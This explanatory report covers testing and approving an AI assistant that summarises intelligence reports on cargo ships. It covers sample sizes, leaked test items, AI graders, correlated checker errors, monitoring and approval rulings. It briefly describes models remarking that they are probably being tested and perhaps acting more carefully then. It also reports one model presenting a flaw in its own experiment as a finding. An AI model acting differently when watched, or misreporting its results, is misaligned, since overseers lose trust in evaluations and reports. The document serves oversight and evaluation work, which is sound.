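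Testers can also overcount their trials. Suppose the 300 pages cover 30 ships, with ten pages on each, and failures on pages about the same ship have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent pages and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Running the same forty reports ten times adds even less, because it measures how much the answer varies by chance, not how the model performs on other ships.

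### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A model does better on a test if it read the answers in training. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models investigate cyberattacks, built by a team from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. The 25 scenarios came from public training exercises whose solutions were online, so the team paraphrased the descriptions, removed the names of companies and people, and gave the evidence files neutral names. They also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training had ended. This last precaution is the strongest, because a model may still recognise a reworded scenario.

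An intelligence agency's old files were never public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. The agency loses this advantage if it sends test items made from those files to a supplier that may use them for training. Items also stop being a fair test once developers have used them to improve the assistant's instructions, so the desk should withhold one set from them until the final test.

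Jajodia and colleagues found another kind of leak in the wording of the questions. In one exercise, the model had to identify which address was responsible for scanning the network, which revealed that a scan took place. They changed the question to whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from where. On the maritime desk, "Which crates hold the magnets?" is similarly easier than "What do the reports say about the crates?", and it also encourages the sycophancy that the varied-view test measures.

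A model may also behave differently if its input looks like a test. Some recent models have produced text during evaluations saying that they were probably being tested. Old dates, unusually tidy reports or an obvious planted contradiction could reveal a test. A model whose training rewarded care in similar exercises might then be less careful with an ordinary request.

Checking whether test results hold in live use requires a comparison with live work. Suppose 3 of 300 test pages are faulty, and so are 12 of 300 live pages that the desk picked at random. If the true error rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in 20. Either the model is more careful in tests or the live material is harder. To find out which, testers can run the live requests again through the test system. If most of the errors disappear, the setting is probably affecting the model, and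 if they remain, the test material was too easy.

### Letting a model do the grading

Few desks can spare 150 working days for checking, so testers often use another language model as the grader. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a test based on the work of security analysts at a large technology company. The grader scored texts about attackers and the causes of attacks from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and attribution, and was required to justify its scores. Senior experts reviewed its verdicts on about 100 articles, and the team revised the grader's instructions over two rounds, until it agreed with the experts more than 95 per cent of the time.

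That figure may be too high. The experts reviewed the grader's verdicts and reasons, so automation bias could have made them agree more readily than if they had scored the texts first. The figure would also be too high if the final count used the same articles that had guided the revisions.

For rare errors, a high rate of agreement means very little. If one statement in 100 is unsupported, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 99 per cent of the time. The desk needs to know separately how many unsupported statements the grader catches and how many sound ones it flags. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the first and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the second. If it flags 5 per cent of all statements, then

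true error rate = (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 1.2%

But if the false alarm rate is really 3 per cent, the same calculation gives a true error rate of 2.3 per cent, and at 5 per cent it gives zero. A mistake of one percentage point in the grader's false alarm rate can therefore make the assistant seem perfect or make it fail the desk's limit by a wide margin. Testers can use a grader to find suspicious statements quickly, but people should check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

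Graders also tend to share the weaknesses of the models they grade. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image from GPT-5.5 that a judge could detect only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. A model that can't reliably operate the software won't do this. Likewise, a grader that sees only the maritime page and its quoted passages can't discover that the speakers in the intercepted call say something else two lines later. The center also cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

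A grader may also favour its own output, a bias called self-preference. A 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). An agency that asked the assistant's own model to compare its pages with those of unaided analysts could conclude that the assistant was better when it was worse. A grader from another company is a sensible precaution, but it could still favour machine-written prose in general. For the comparison with unaided analysts, the desk should use human raters who don't know who or what wrote each page.

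### Quizzes and real workloads

Test results can depend as much on the choice of task as on the grader. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two tests of GPT-4o, a model that developers have long since replaced. On CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, it scored 91.25 per cent, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 per cent. It did much worse on CyberThreat-Eval, which follows analysts' daily work of deciding which articles deserve attention, searching for more information, and drafting a report.

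For the first stage, experts had labelled 488 articles. The published rates imply that 99 were worth pursuing and that GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted 273, including 98 of the 99. It missed only one, but an analyst who relied on it would have read 175 articles that were not worth pursuing. When it matched the behaviour in a report to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, only 28 per cent of its matches were right, and it found 23 per cent of the techniques it should have.

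A quiz lists the right answer among the options and rewards a model for remembering facts. It also leaves out the large amount of irrelevant material an analyst sees each day, so it can't show how many useless articles a model would pass on to the analyst. Quiz answers are marked only right or wrong, but the experts' typical complaint about GPT-4o's drafts was that they were accurate but sparse. Automatic scores can also miss sparseness. In a pilot test by Chen and colleagues, measures of similarity to a reference text ranked a thin summary above a detailed one that analysts preferred.

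Palmieri and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the model's apparent advantage over experts is an artefact of the quiz. The quiz does measure knowledge, and CyberThreat-Eval scores models against experts' labels without showing how closely a second team of experts would have matched those labels. Some of the 175 rejected articles may have been borderline. The scores are also dated, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did far better than earlier models on the Canadian test and both now have successors.

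The gap between benchmark results and performance at work persists in newer models, though. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the design of its October round. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a further test of six models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

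*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the items on the marking scheme. This score doesn't measure how much of the work was usable. Staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Similarly, a maritime page can earn most of its marks and still name the wrong ship.

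A model that runs tests can mistake a flaw in the test for a finding. In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A tester on the maritime desk should read a sample of the raw output, including blank answers, before believing any score.

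The desk can use few error rates from published studies. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a system for open-source intelligence. That study reported a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others couldn't reproduce. The desk therefore needs to build a test from its own requests and reports.

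### When the assistant or its users change

Test results describe the assistant as it was on the day of the test. When the assistant later changes, some of the evidence still holds, so the desk doesn't have to start again, but it needs to know which results depended on the part that changed.

| Change | Results it weakens | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Nearly everything about the content of the pages | The full set, on sealed pages |
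| New standing instructions | Caveats, sycophancy, willingness to answer | Unsupported statements, varied views, missing evidence |
| New search index | Omissions and source confusion | A decisive fact in one report, a rumour in several |
| New group of users | What human review catches | Planted errors, with the new users |

The reference-checking software's log is still usable as evidence after the language model is replaced, because the software works the same way whatever text it receives. This is another reason to use simple guards where possible.

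After a change, testers should run the old and new versions on the same reports and compare the results page by page. Suppose the new version corrects ten faulty pages and introduces faults into eight correct ones. That leaves two fewer faulty pages, but the analysts now face eight faults they haven't learnt to look for. If one of the eight concerns whether the cargo is still aboard, the desk might reasonably keep the old version.

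Even if the contract requires the supplier to announce every model change, the desk should check for unannounced ones by running the same twenty requests every night and looking for sudden differences in the output. The source material can also change while the software stays the same, for example when smugglers start using a new kind of false manifest.

The desk has to keep checking the assistant's drafts in live use to notice drift. Suppose it picks 20 drafts at random each month and compares every statement with the reports. If one statement in 100 is unsupported, which is the limit, and errors are independent, about 22 per cent of drafts will be faulty, so the desk should expect to find four or five. It could set an alarm to go off at nine or more faulty drafts, which would happen by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of months at that error rate. But if the error rate doubled, the alarm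 would have only a 40 per cent chance of going off in any month, and the desk would take two and a half months on average to notice. Checking more drafts would shorten the delay but take more staff time.

The desk should suspend the assistant immediately after certain events, without waiting to count errors. These might include a false decisive statement reaching an official, the model obeying an instruction hidden in a source, and a change of model without notice. The desk should agree the list before launch, when nobody yet depends on the assistant, and name the person who can switch it off. Suspension is only realistic if the analysts can still do the work without the assistant, which is one more reason for them to keep writing some pages unaided.

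### Who checks the evidence

The supplier knows the most about the model and can run the most tests, but it wants to sell the product and can't see the classified reports. Although the agency has the reports and the users, its managers may already have promised savings, and the team that built the assistant will be inclined to see a bad result as an exception. An independent assessor has less to gain from approval, but needs clearance, technical skill and enough time to rerun some of the tests.

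An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US agency, can demand records and report to Congress. These powers are most useful for finding out whether the desk did what it promised in its assurance case, such as checking 20 drafts every month. Inspectors usually investigate after the event, so they can't replace an assessor before launch. The periodic audits that ICD 505 requires help only if the desk kept the test pages, the model version and the individual verdicts.

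Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, as reproduced on congress.wiki, requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer whom the Director of National Intelligence designates, to set standards for testing AI models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for qualities such as performance, safety and trustworthiness across common uses, such as machine translation and object detection and recognition. The law doesn't mention summaries or written assessments, but its wording could cover them.

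The same section required the director to establish wider policies by 22 December 2024 and review them every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines on monitoring models continuously, deciding when to retrain or retire them, writing performance targets into suppliers' contracts, and tracking which other systems a retrained model affects. As far as possible, they must also cover publicly available models that an agency hosts in a classified environment, which could include the model behind the maritime assistant.

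The text requires testing standards to be set but gives no deadline, so they may not exist yet. Any that do exist may not suit a maritime desk. The assurance case should cite the actual standard and its version, or record the lack of one as a residual doubt.

IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, has also funded work on the problem through its BENGAL programme (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations). The programme aims to find and measure how language models can fail or mislead, and to develop methods for dealing with these failures. Such research could give the desk better tests, but the desk would still have to run them on its own assistant.

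### Review under secrecy

Outside researchers can't rerun a test on classified reports. They also can't tell a careful agency from a careless one if both publish the same assurances. Agencies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, because a published test would show an adversary which deceptions work, and its questions could end up in the next model's training data.

These reasons justify withholding the test items, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding how testers chose the pages, how many they checked, how many errors they found and who counted them. For a routine use, an agency could publish all of that without naming any ships. For sensitive uses it could publish less, since even an error rate might help an adversary choose what to target.

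People with clearances, including inspectors general, congressional committees and perhaps allied agencies, can review the rest. This addresses the concern only if they examine the evidence. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved the aircraft's safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports, even though secrecy did not prevent it from doing so. Cleared reviewers are also few, and many have spent their careers in the agencies they review, so they may share the analysts' assumptions.

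An agency could partly open the process by building a public version of the test from invented or declassified reports. University researchers could rerun it, criticise the scoring and try to trick the assistant's model. They would learn whether the method works, though not how the assistant performs on real intelligence. The agency could then give the cleared reviewers both sets of results. If the assistant made far more errors on the secret reports than on the public ones, the public test would be too easy, and the agency could tell outsiders so without revealing the secret reports.

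## A worked assurance case

The case below is an illustration, and the desk's test results and limits are fictional. A real agency would need its own. The case starts with summaries, because people can check them against the reports, and then adds the judgement about the cargo.

### The scope of use and the top claim

| Part of the scope | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarise up to forty English reports about one cargo ship on one page, with a link from every statement to its source |
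| Users | Analysts who cover shipping and have passed this year's planted-error test |
| Decision | Whether to ask the next port to inspect the cargo |
| Excluded uses | Boardings, strikes and other military action; crisis reporting; answers needed within two hours; text from other AI tools |
| Worst credible consequence | An official clears a ship that is carrying controlled parts, and the parts reach a weapons programme |

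The last row is easy to get wrong. A needless inspection delays a port by a few hours, so analysts who considered only needless inspections would set their limits too loosely.

The top claim is that at most 3 in 100 reviewed pages contain a serious error, meaning one that could change the official's decision. Before the assistant runs, the desk lists the decisive facts for each request, usually three.

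The agency bases the limit on how often its analysts make serious errors without the assistant. Suppose colleagues checked 500 pages that the desk's analysts had written unaided and found serious errors on 20 of them, or 4 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6 per cent, so the agency sets the limit at 3 per cent, a little below the observed rate. It also keeps a separate count of errors that would clear a suspect ship, because a fall in needless inspections could otherwise hide a rise in missed shipments.

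### Six claims about summaries

In these claims, a draft is the page as the analyst receives it, after all automatic checks.

1. Support: at most 1 in 100 drafts contain a decisive statement that the reports do not support.
   - 1.1. Every statement has a working reference.
   - 1.2. At most 1 in 300 decisive statements, and 1 in 100 of the others, go beyond the report they cite.
2. Omission: at most 2 in 100 drafts leave out a decisive fact that the reports contain.
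3. Sourcing: at most 1 in 100 drafts contain a sourcing error that affects a decisive statement.
   - 3.1. Decisive statements name the right source.
   - 3.2. The page does not present copies of one report as independent.
4. Independence from the analyst's view: the analyst's stated view changes a decisive statement in at most 1 in 100 sets of reports.
5. Review: analysts catch at least 80 per cent of unsupported decisive statements, and at least half of the decisive omissions and sourcing errors.
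6. Monitoring: if the error rate doubles, the desk notices within three months on average.

The limit for support is strict because one invented fact can send inspectors to an empty ship. The desk's evidence is the log of its reference-checking software and a review by two analysts, who compared every decisive statement in 300 drafts with the report it cites. They found no faults, which supports a limit of 1 in 100 drafts by the rule of three. They also checked 500 other statements and found one error, which gives an upper bound of just under 1 per cent on the error rate for those statements. The strongest defeater is that most of the 300 drafts concerned well-documented ships. The desk therefore excludes ships with fewer than ten reports until it has tested drafts about them separately.

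To measure omissions, testers put a decisive fact in only one of the forty reports and count how often the draft leaves it out. Omissions made up half of the serious errors on the unaided pages and affected 2 per cent of those pages. The desk won't accept drafts with a higher rate. The assistant missed the planted fact in one of 300 sets, so the upper bound on its omission rate is 1.6 per cent. But testers can plant only facts they have thought of, and they may not have considered whether the ship is a decoy. Officials can help by adding facts that surprised them in past cases. The approver accepts the residual doubt in writing for port inspections.

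Crediting a dock worker's rumour to a customs officer can do as much harm as inventing a statement, so sourcing gets the same limit as support. Testers compare the record behind each decisive statement with the original report, plant reworded copies of a rumour in half of the 300 sets, and find no errors. The defeater here is a shared origin that no report reveals, for example when a journalist and a port agent both spoke to the same unnamed dock worker. No software can find that link in the forty reports, so the page must show "origin not established" where the desk doesn't know the origin, and use "independent" only for sources the desk has traced.

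For the fourth claim, testers run each of 300 sets of reports with no view from the analyst, with "likely" and with "unlikely", and compare the decisive statements in the drafts. They repeat any set in which the drafts differ, to separate the effect of the view from chance, and no differences remain. The limit has to be strict because the reviewer is usually the analyst who holds the view, and may see nothing wrong with a page that reflects it. The analyst's view could still influence the draft through their choice of reports, so the desk supplies every report filed under the ship's registration number, though misfiled reports will still be missing.

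The desk can measure how well analysts review by planting errors for them to find. To show a catch rate of at least 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, analysts have to find 87 of 100 planted unsupported statements. To show a rate of at least half with the same confidence, they have to find 59 of 100 planted omissions and 59 of 100 planted sourcing errors. These rates bring the total below 3 per cent. The strongest defeater is that the automatic checks remove the obvious errors, so those that reach the analyst may be harder to spot than the planted ones. The desk should therefore plant copies of errors that got past the checks. It will have few of these in the first year, and the approver accepts the remaining doubt until the desk has more.

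The desk monitors the assistant by checking 20 random drafts a month, and it raises an alarm if nine or more are faulty. If the desk sends out 40 pages a month, a doubled error rate would add about three serious errors before the alarm went off, which the agency accepts for port inspections. A full check of 20 drafts takes 10 to 20 working days, so a busy manager will be tempted to drop it. The software therefore switches the assistant off if nobody has entered last month's results by the fifth of the month. A manager could still have someone enter results from a careless check, so an auditor rechecks two of the 20 drafts.

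### Adding up the branches

| Branch | Drafts with a serious error, at most | Share that review catches | Left on reviewed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Omission | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Sourcing | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Analyst's view | 1% | None assumed | 1.0% |
| Total | 5% | | 2.7% |

Adding the branches is safe even if they overlap, because counting a page with two faults twice can only overstate the true share. The total depends heavily on how carefully analysts review the drafts. If tired analysts approve them without reading, up to 5 per cent of pages could have a serious error, which is a higher share than when analysts work unaided.

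The first two columns rest on seven test results: four limits for drafts and three catch rates. Each is held with 95 per cent confidence, so in the worst case the chance that at least one is wrong is 7 × 5, or 35 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the desk would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* arrived at the same figure for part of a case about cyber misuse, which also had seven inputs. A clean test of a 1 per cent limit would then require about 490 pages instead of 300.

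The desk can avoid most of this arithmetic by testing the top claim directly. If testers check 300 reviewed pages and find no more than three serious errors, the upper bound is at most 2.6 per cent, however the branches interact. An assistant that only just met the limit would nearly always fail this test, but one that averages two serious errors per 300 pages would pass about 86 per cent of the time. The branches are still necessary because they show what to retest after a change and include searches for faults that a tester reading the finished page would also miss.

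### Checks that fail together

An approver may still want one number for confidence in the whole case. *Assurance 2.0* lets authors multiply their confidence in the subclaims if these are independent. If they aren't, authors can add up the doubts, which gives a cautious lower limit. The results are often useless. In one example from *Assessing confidence*, three pieces of evidence had confidence figures of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Combined with the figures for four side claims, these gave 20 per cent by multiplication and zero by adding doubts. Both methods also penalise thorough cases, because every extra claim lowers the result.

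*Assurance 2.0* cites a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 other ways to calculate confidence. They altered the examples from the methods' inventors and found that every method could give implausible results. *Assessing confidence* describes interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of such calculations and one had a positive opinion.

Multiplying the confidence levels of branches gives the wrong answer when the branches share a cause, and the direction of the error depends on how the branches relate. Suppose the approver is 90 per cent sure of each of the claims about support, omission and sourcing, and the evidence for all three comes from one grading model. If the only doubt is whether the grader works, the three claims either all hold or all fail, so the right figure for all three together is 90 per cent. Multiplying gives 73 per cent, which is too low.

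Multiplying the failure rates of two defences against the same error gives an estimate that is too optimistic, which is more dangerous than one that is too pessimistic. If the assistant's own model checks its drafts and misses one in ten errors that testers planted, the case's author may assume that it also misses one in ten of the assistant's own errors. It will probably miss many more, because the same wording can mislead the model both when it writes a draft and when it checks it.

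A different model helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each. The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, averaged 0.21. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

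effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If that factor held on the maritime desk, a checker that missed 10 per cent of planted errors would miss 77 per cent of the assistant's own. With four unsupported statements in every 100, about three would get through, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent. The desk can't adopt this factor because it comes from a different task, but it shows how wrong the assumption of independence can be.

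Buying the checker from another company also doesn't ensure that it will make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were individually more accurate. In the newer study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of the leading models from different companies were about as similar as those of three Gemini models.

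The desk could also try a checker of a different design, called a decision model. Decision models are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer, such as "supported" or "not supported", and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and were often no more accurate. But when Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5 per cent. Some of this agreement may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the instructions omitted. Passing Jev's low-confidence cases to a language model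 raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Weaker models may be more useful as checkers than their scores suggest. In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without the other models. A weak model should therefore flag possible errors for a person to review instead of voting.

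The desk can choose a second checker by counting the errors it catches that the first one missed. Suppose people have found 50 real unsupported statements in old drafts, and the first checker catches 30. Another leading model catches 33, but only 4 of the 20 that the first one missed. An older, smaller model catches 25, including 12 of those 20. The smaller model is the better choice if the analysts can tolerate its false alarms. Simple software that compares dates, tonnages and ship registration numbers with the reports is better still for those details, because it doesn't interpret the text. The worked case measures the unsupported statements left in drafts after all these checks have run, so it doesn't need to multiply the checkers' miss rates.

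### From summaries to judgements

The page also contains the judgement that the ship is likely (about 70 per cent) to be carrying controlled parts. The claims about support, omission and sourcing still apply unchanged, since a judgement based on an invented fact is unsound even if it is right. Monthly checks against the reports can still be used to monitor the statements, but they can't show whether the likelihoods are drifting. The claim about the analyst's view needs a new measure, and the case needs three new claims.

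| Claim | Measure and limit | Reason for the limit | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Independence from the analyst's view | The likelihood moves towards the analyst by at most 5 points on average | Two analysts with opposite views then differ by 10 points, the width of "roughly even chance" | A small average can hide large shifts in close cases |
| 7. Calibration | The Brier score is no worse than that of unaided analysts on the same old cases | A less accurate assistant would make good judgements worse | Cargoes that became known may differ from those that stayed secret |
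| 8. Alternatives considered | After testers add a report that favours another explanation, the likelihood falls in at least 95 of 100 sets | A few of the added reports will be ambiguous | Testers try only the explanations they have thought of |
| 9. Analytic confidence | The rating drops to low in at least 90 of 100 sets that have lost their decisive reports, and stays higher in 90 of 100 complete sets | The official should be able to tell a sound basis from a guess nine times in ten | The assistant may be counting reports instead of weighing them |

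Testers can answer the first of these defeaters by recording the shift in each set as well as the average, and the last by replacing the decisive reports with the same number of irrelevant ones, so that counting reports no longer works. The other two remain as residual doubts.

The evidence for these claims is weaker than for summaries, mainly because few outcomes are known. To estimate within 5 percentage points how often the assistant's 70 per cent judgements come true, the desk needs about 320 of them with known outcomes. If port inspections settle 30 a year, collecting that many will take more than ten years. The supplier will have replaced the model many times by then, so the desk has to rely on its archive instead.

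Review is also weaker, because analysts can't check a likelihood against a document. The planted-error results therefore don't measure how well analysts catch bad judgements, and the second case has no figure equivalent to the 80 per cent in the first.

### The ruling

Before anyone decides, a second team should try to refute the top claim. *Assurance 2.0* calls the result a countercase and notes that it needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The maritime team might look for one kind of manifest that the assistant always misreads. A team that works completely independently of the original argument may raise objections that don't bear on it, so the second team should start from the six claims and the defeaters the authors say they have answered.

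ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires US intelligence agencies to have a process for approving each AI system for its particular use, so the same assistant can receive different rulings for different uses.

| Use | Ruling | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with source links, for port inspections | Approve for 12 months | A false decisive statement reaches an official; nine or more drafts in a month are faulty; the supplier changes the model; managers cut the review below 30 minutes |
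| Judgements about the cargo | Approve only as a challenge to a judgement the analyst has already written | Analysts' final likelihoods prove less accurate than their first ones; analysts see the assistant's figure before recording their own |
| Time-critical action, such as a boarding | Refuse | A separate case, with tests on crisis reports and a much lower error limit, succeeds |

Under the second ruling, the analyst records a likelihood and the reasons for it, and the software locks them. The assistant, which hasn't seen them, then gives its own likelihood and reasons. Suppose the analyst wrote 70 per cent and the assistant gives 45, citing a report that the port agent has lied before. The analyst rereads that report and settles on 60. Only the 60 goes on the page, but the desk keeps all three figures so that it can later score them against the outcome and learn whether the challenges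 help. A bad judgement from the assistant can still do harm, but only if it persuades someone who has already thought about the question. This ruling can stand despite the weak evidence for calibration because the official never relies on the assistant's figure.

The third ruling is based on the worst consequence, which is that an armed boarding may start a fight before anyone opens a crate. If an inspection finds only kitchen tiles, the inspectors can apologize. A boarding would require 30,000 clean test pages, and the desk has far too few crisis reports to supply them. People planning a boarding may use the assistant's links to find the relevant reports, but they have to read the reports themselves.

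Suspension should be immediate when one of these conditions occurs. ICD 505 requires 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, and notice of unexpected changes as soon as practicable. A desk whose pages go to other agencies should agree with them in advance that an emergency suspension counts as unexpected.

### The case and the Chinese ship

The first table would have ruled out the false report about the Chinese ship. The report was an assessment, drew on different kinds of sources, and supported an armed boarding, which the scope excludes and the third ruling disallows. The claim about review would also have failed, because whoever looked at the report before it circulated did not stop it.

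Which other claims would have failed depends on how the chatbot went wrong. If no document mentioned nuclear components, the claim about support would have failed. If the chatbot had used another vessel's manifest, the claim about sourcing would have failed. A leading question from the analyst would suggest that the fourth claim had failed. If the cargo was an ordinary industrial part with a possible nuclear use, the eighth claim would have failed, but the six claims about summaries might all have held. In that case, an agency that had approved the tool based on its summaries would have had no warning.

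All this assumes the analyst used a tool with an assurance case, but a case for one assistant does not stop an analyst from opening another. ICD 505 requires agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse, including anonymous complaints where appropriate, but most of the directive does not apply to free public tools. It is also unclear whether the directive covered this analyst, who worked for a military headquarters. Even a rule that clearly applied would mostly help after the misuse had happened.

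The agency has more control over the reports that leave the desk than over what analysts type into a chat window. Its distribution software could refuse any report in the standard format unless each decisive statement links to its source document. For the Chinese ship, the analyst would have had to link the words about nuclear components to a line in the manifest or an intercepted message. An analyst in a hurry could ask the chatbot to supply the links, so someone else has to read the linked documents. The recipients also need a rule that nobody prepares a boarding until a person outside the reporting desk has seen the original evidence.

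An analyst could still read a chatbot's answer aloud in a meeting or retype it into an email, and no software can catch this reliably. The approver should list this as a residual doubt and ask each year how often it happens. Analysts will have less reason to do it if the approved assistant is good and easy to use.

### Whether the case is too slow for wartime

If a desk spends months on tests during a war, the delay may do more harm than the errors would have. Schuler reports that the Pentagon's January strategy calls for AI support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and for faster conversion of intelligence into military capability. Adversaries won't wait for testing to finish either. Schuler also reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to collect information on US naval forces and build targeting material.

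Most of the work in an assurance case happens before the crisis and isn't repeated for each page. During the crisis, the desk spends 30 minutes on review. The ship episode also suggests that skipping the checks may save little time, since the military had to call off an operation it had already begun. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports a related warning that Shen Yi of Fudan University gave the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the risks of putting speed before verification. A Chinese outlet has an obvious interest in this story, but the observation is sound.

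The objection is stronger for retesting. One person needs 150 to 300 working days to check every statement on 300 pages, and suppliers may release a new model before the test of the old one is finished. The desk can shorten later tests because it already knows the decisive facts in its old sets of reports. If checking only those facts takes an hour a page, one person can check 300 pages in 40 working days, and five people can do it in eight. A delay of eight working days is acceptable in most wars, and the desk can use the old model in the meantime.

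If even that takes too long, the desk should make a weaker claim. *Assurance 2.0* recommends weakening claims when a use needs less assurance, rather than removing subclaims, which leaves gaps in the argument. In the first week of a war, the desk could have the assistant list which of the forty reports mention the cargo and quote the exact passages, instead of writing a summary. Ordinary software can verify the quotations, so the remaining risk is that the assistant misses a report.

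### The comparison with human analysts

The second objection is that no one requires human analysts to produce 300 clean pages before they write about a ship. This is largely right about current practice. Agencies do evaluate analysts' work, but they rate the quality of the finished product and don't count its errors. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, uses a form to rate human analysis against ICD 203, and Blasch and colleagues modified that form to create their proposed scorecard for AI systems.

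The worked case meets the objection by applying the same test to people. Its 3 per cent limit is based on colleagues' checks of 500 pages that analysts had produced without the assistant. If those checks had found serious errors on 10 per cent of the pages, the desk would have discovered a problem in its own work, and refusing an assistant that stayed below 3 per cent would have been hard to defend. An agency that demands perfection from the assistant but has never counted its analysts' mistakes may be rejecting an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

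An agency still has reasons to ask for more evidence about a model than about a new analyst. The analyst starts with small tasks under a supervisor, who sees how the analyst reasons and can gradually assign broader ones. A model can go to every desk on the day the agency approves it. Its errors can also repeat across desks. Twenty analysts who meet an unfamiliar abbreviation on a manifest will probably not all misread it the same way, and one may ask a colleague. If they all use the same assistant, their desks could send out the same mistake on the same morning, and an official who compared their pages would take the agreement as confirmation. The limit that suits one maritime desk is therefore too loose for an assistant that the whole agency uses.
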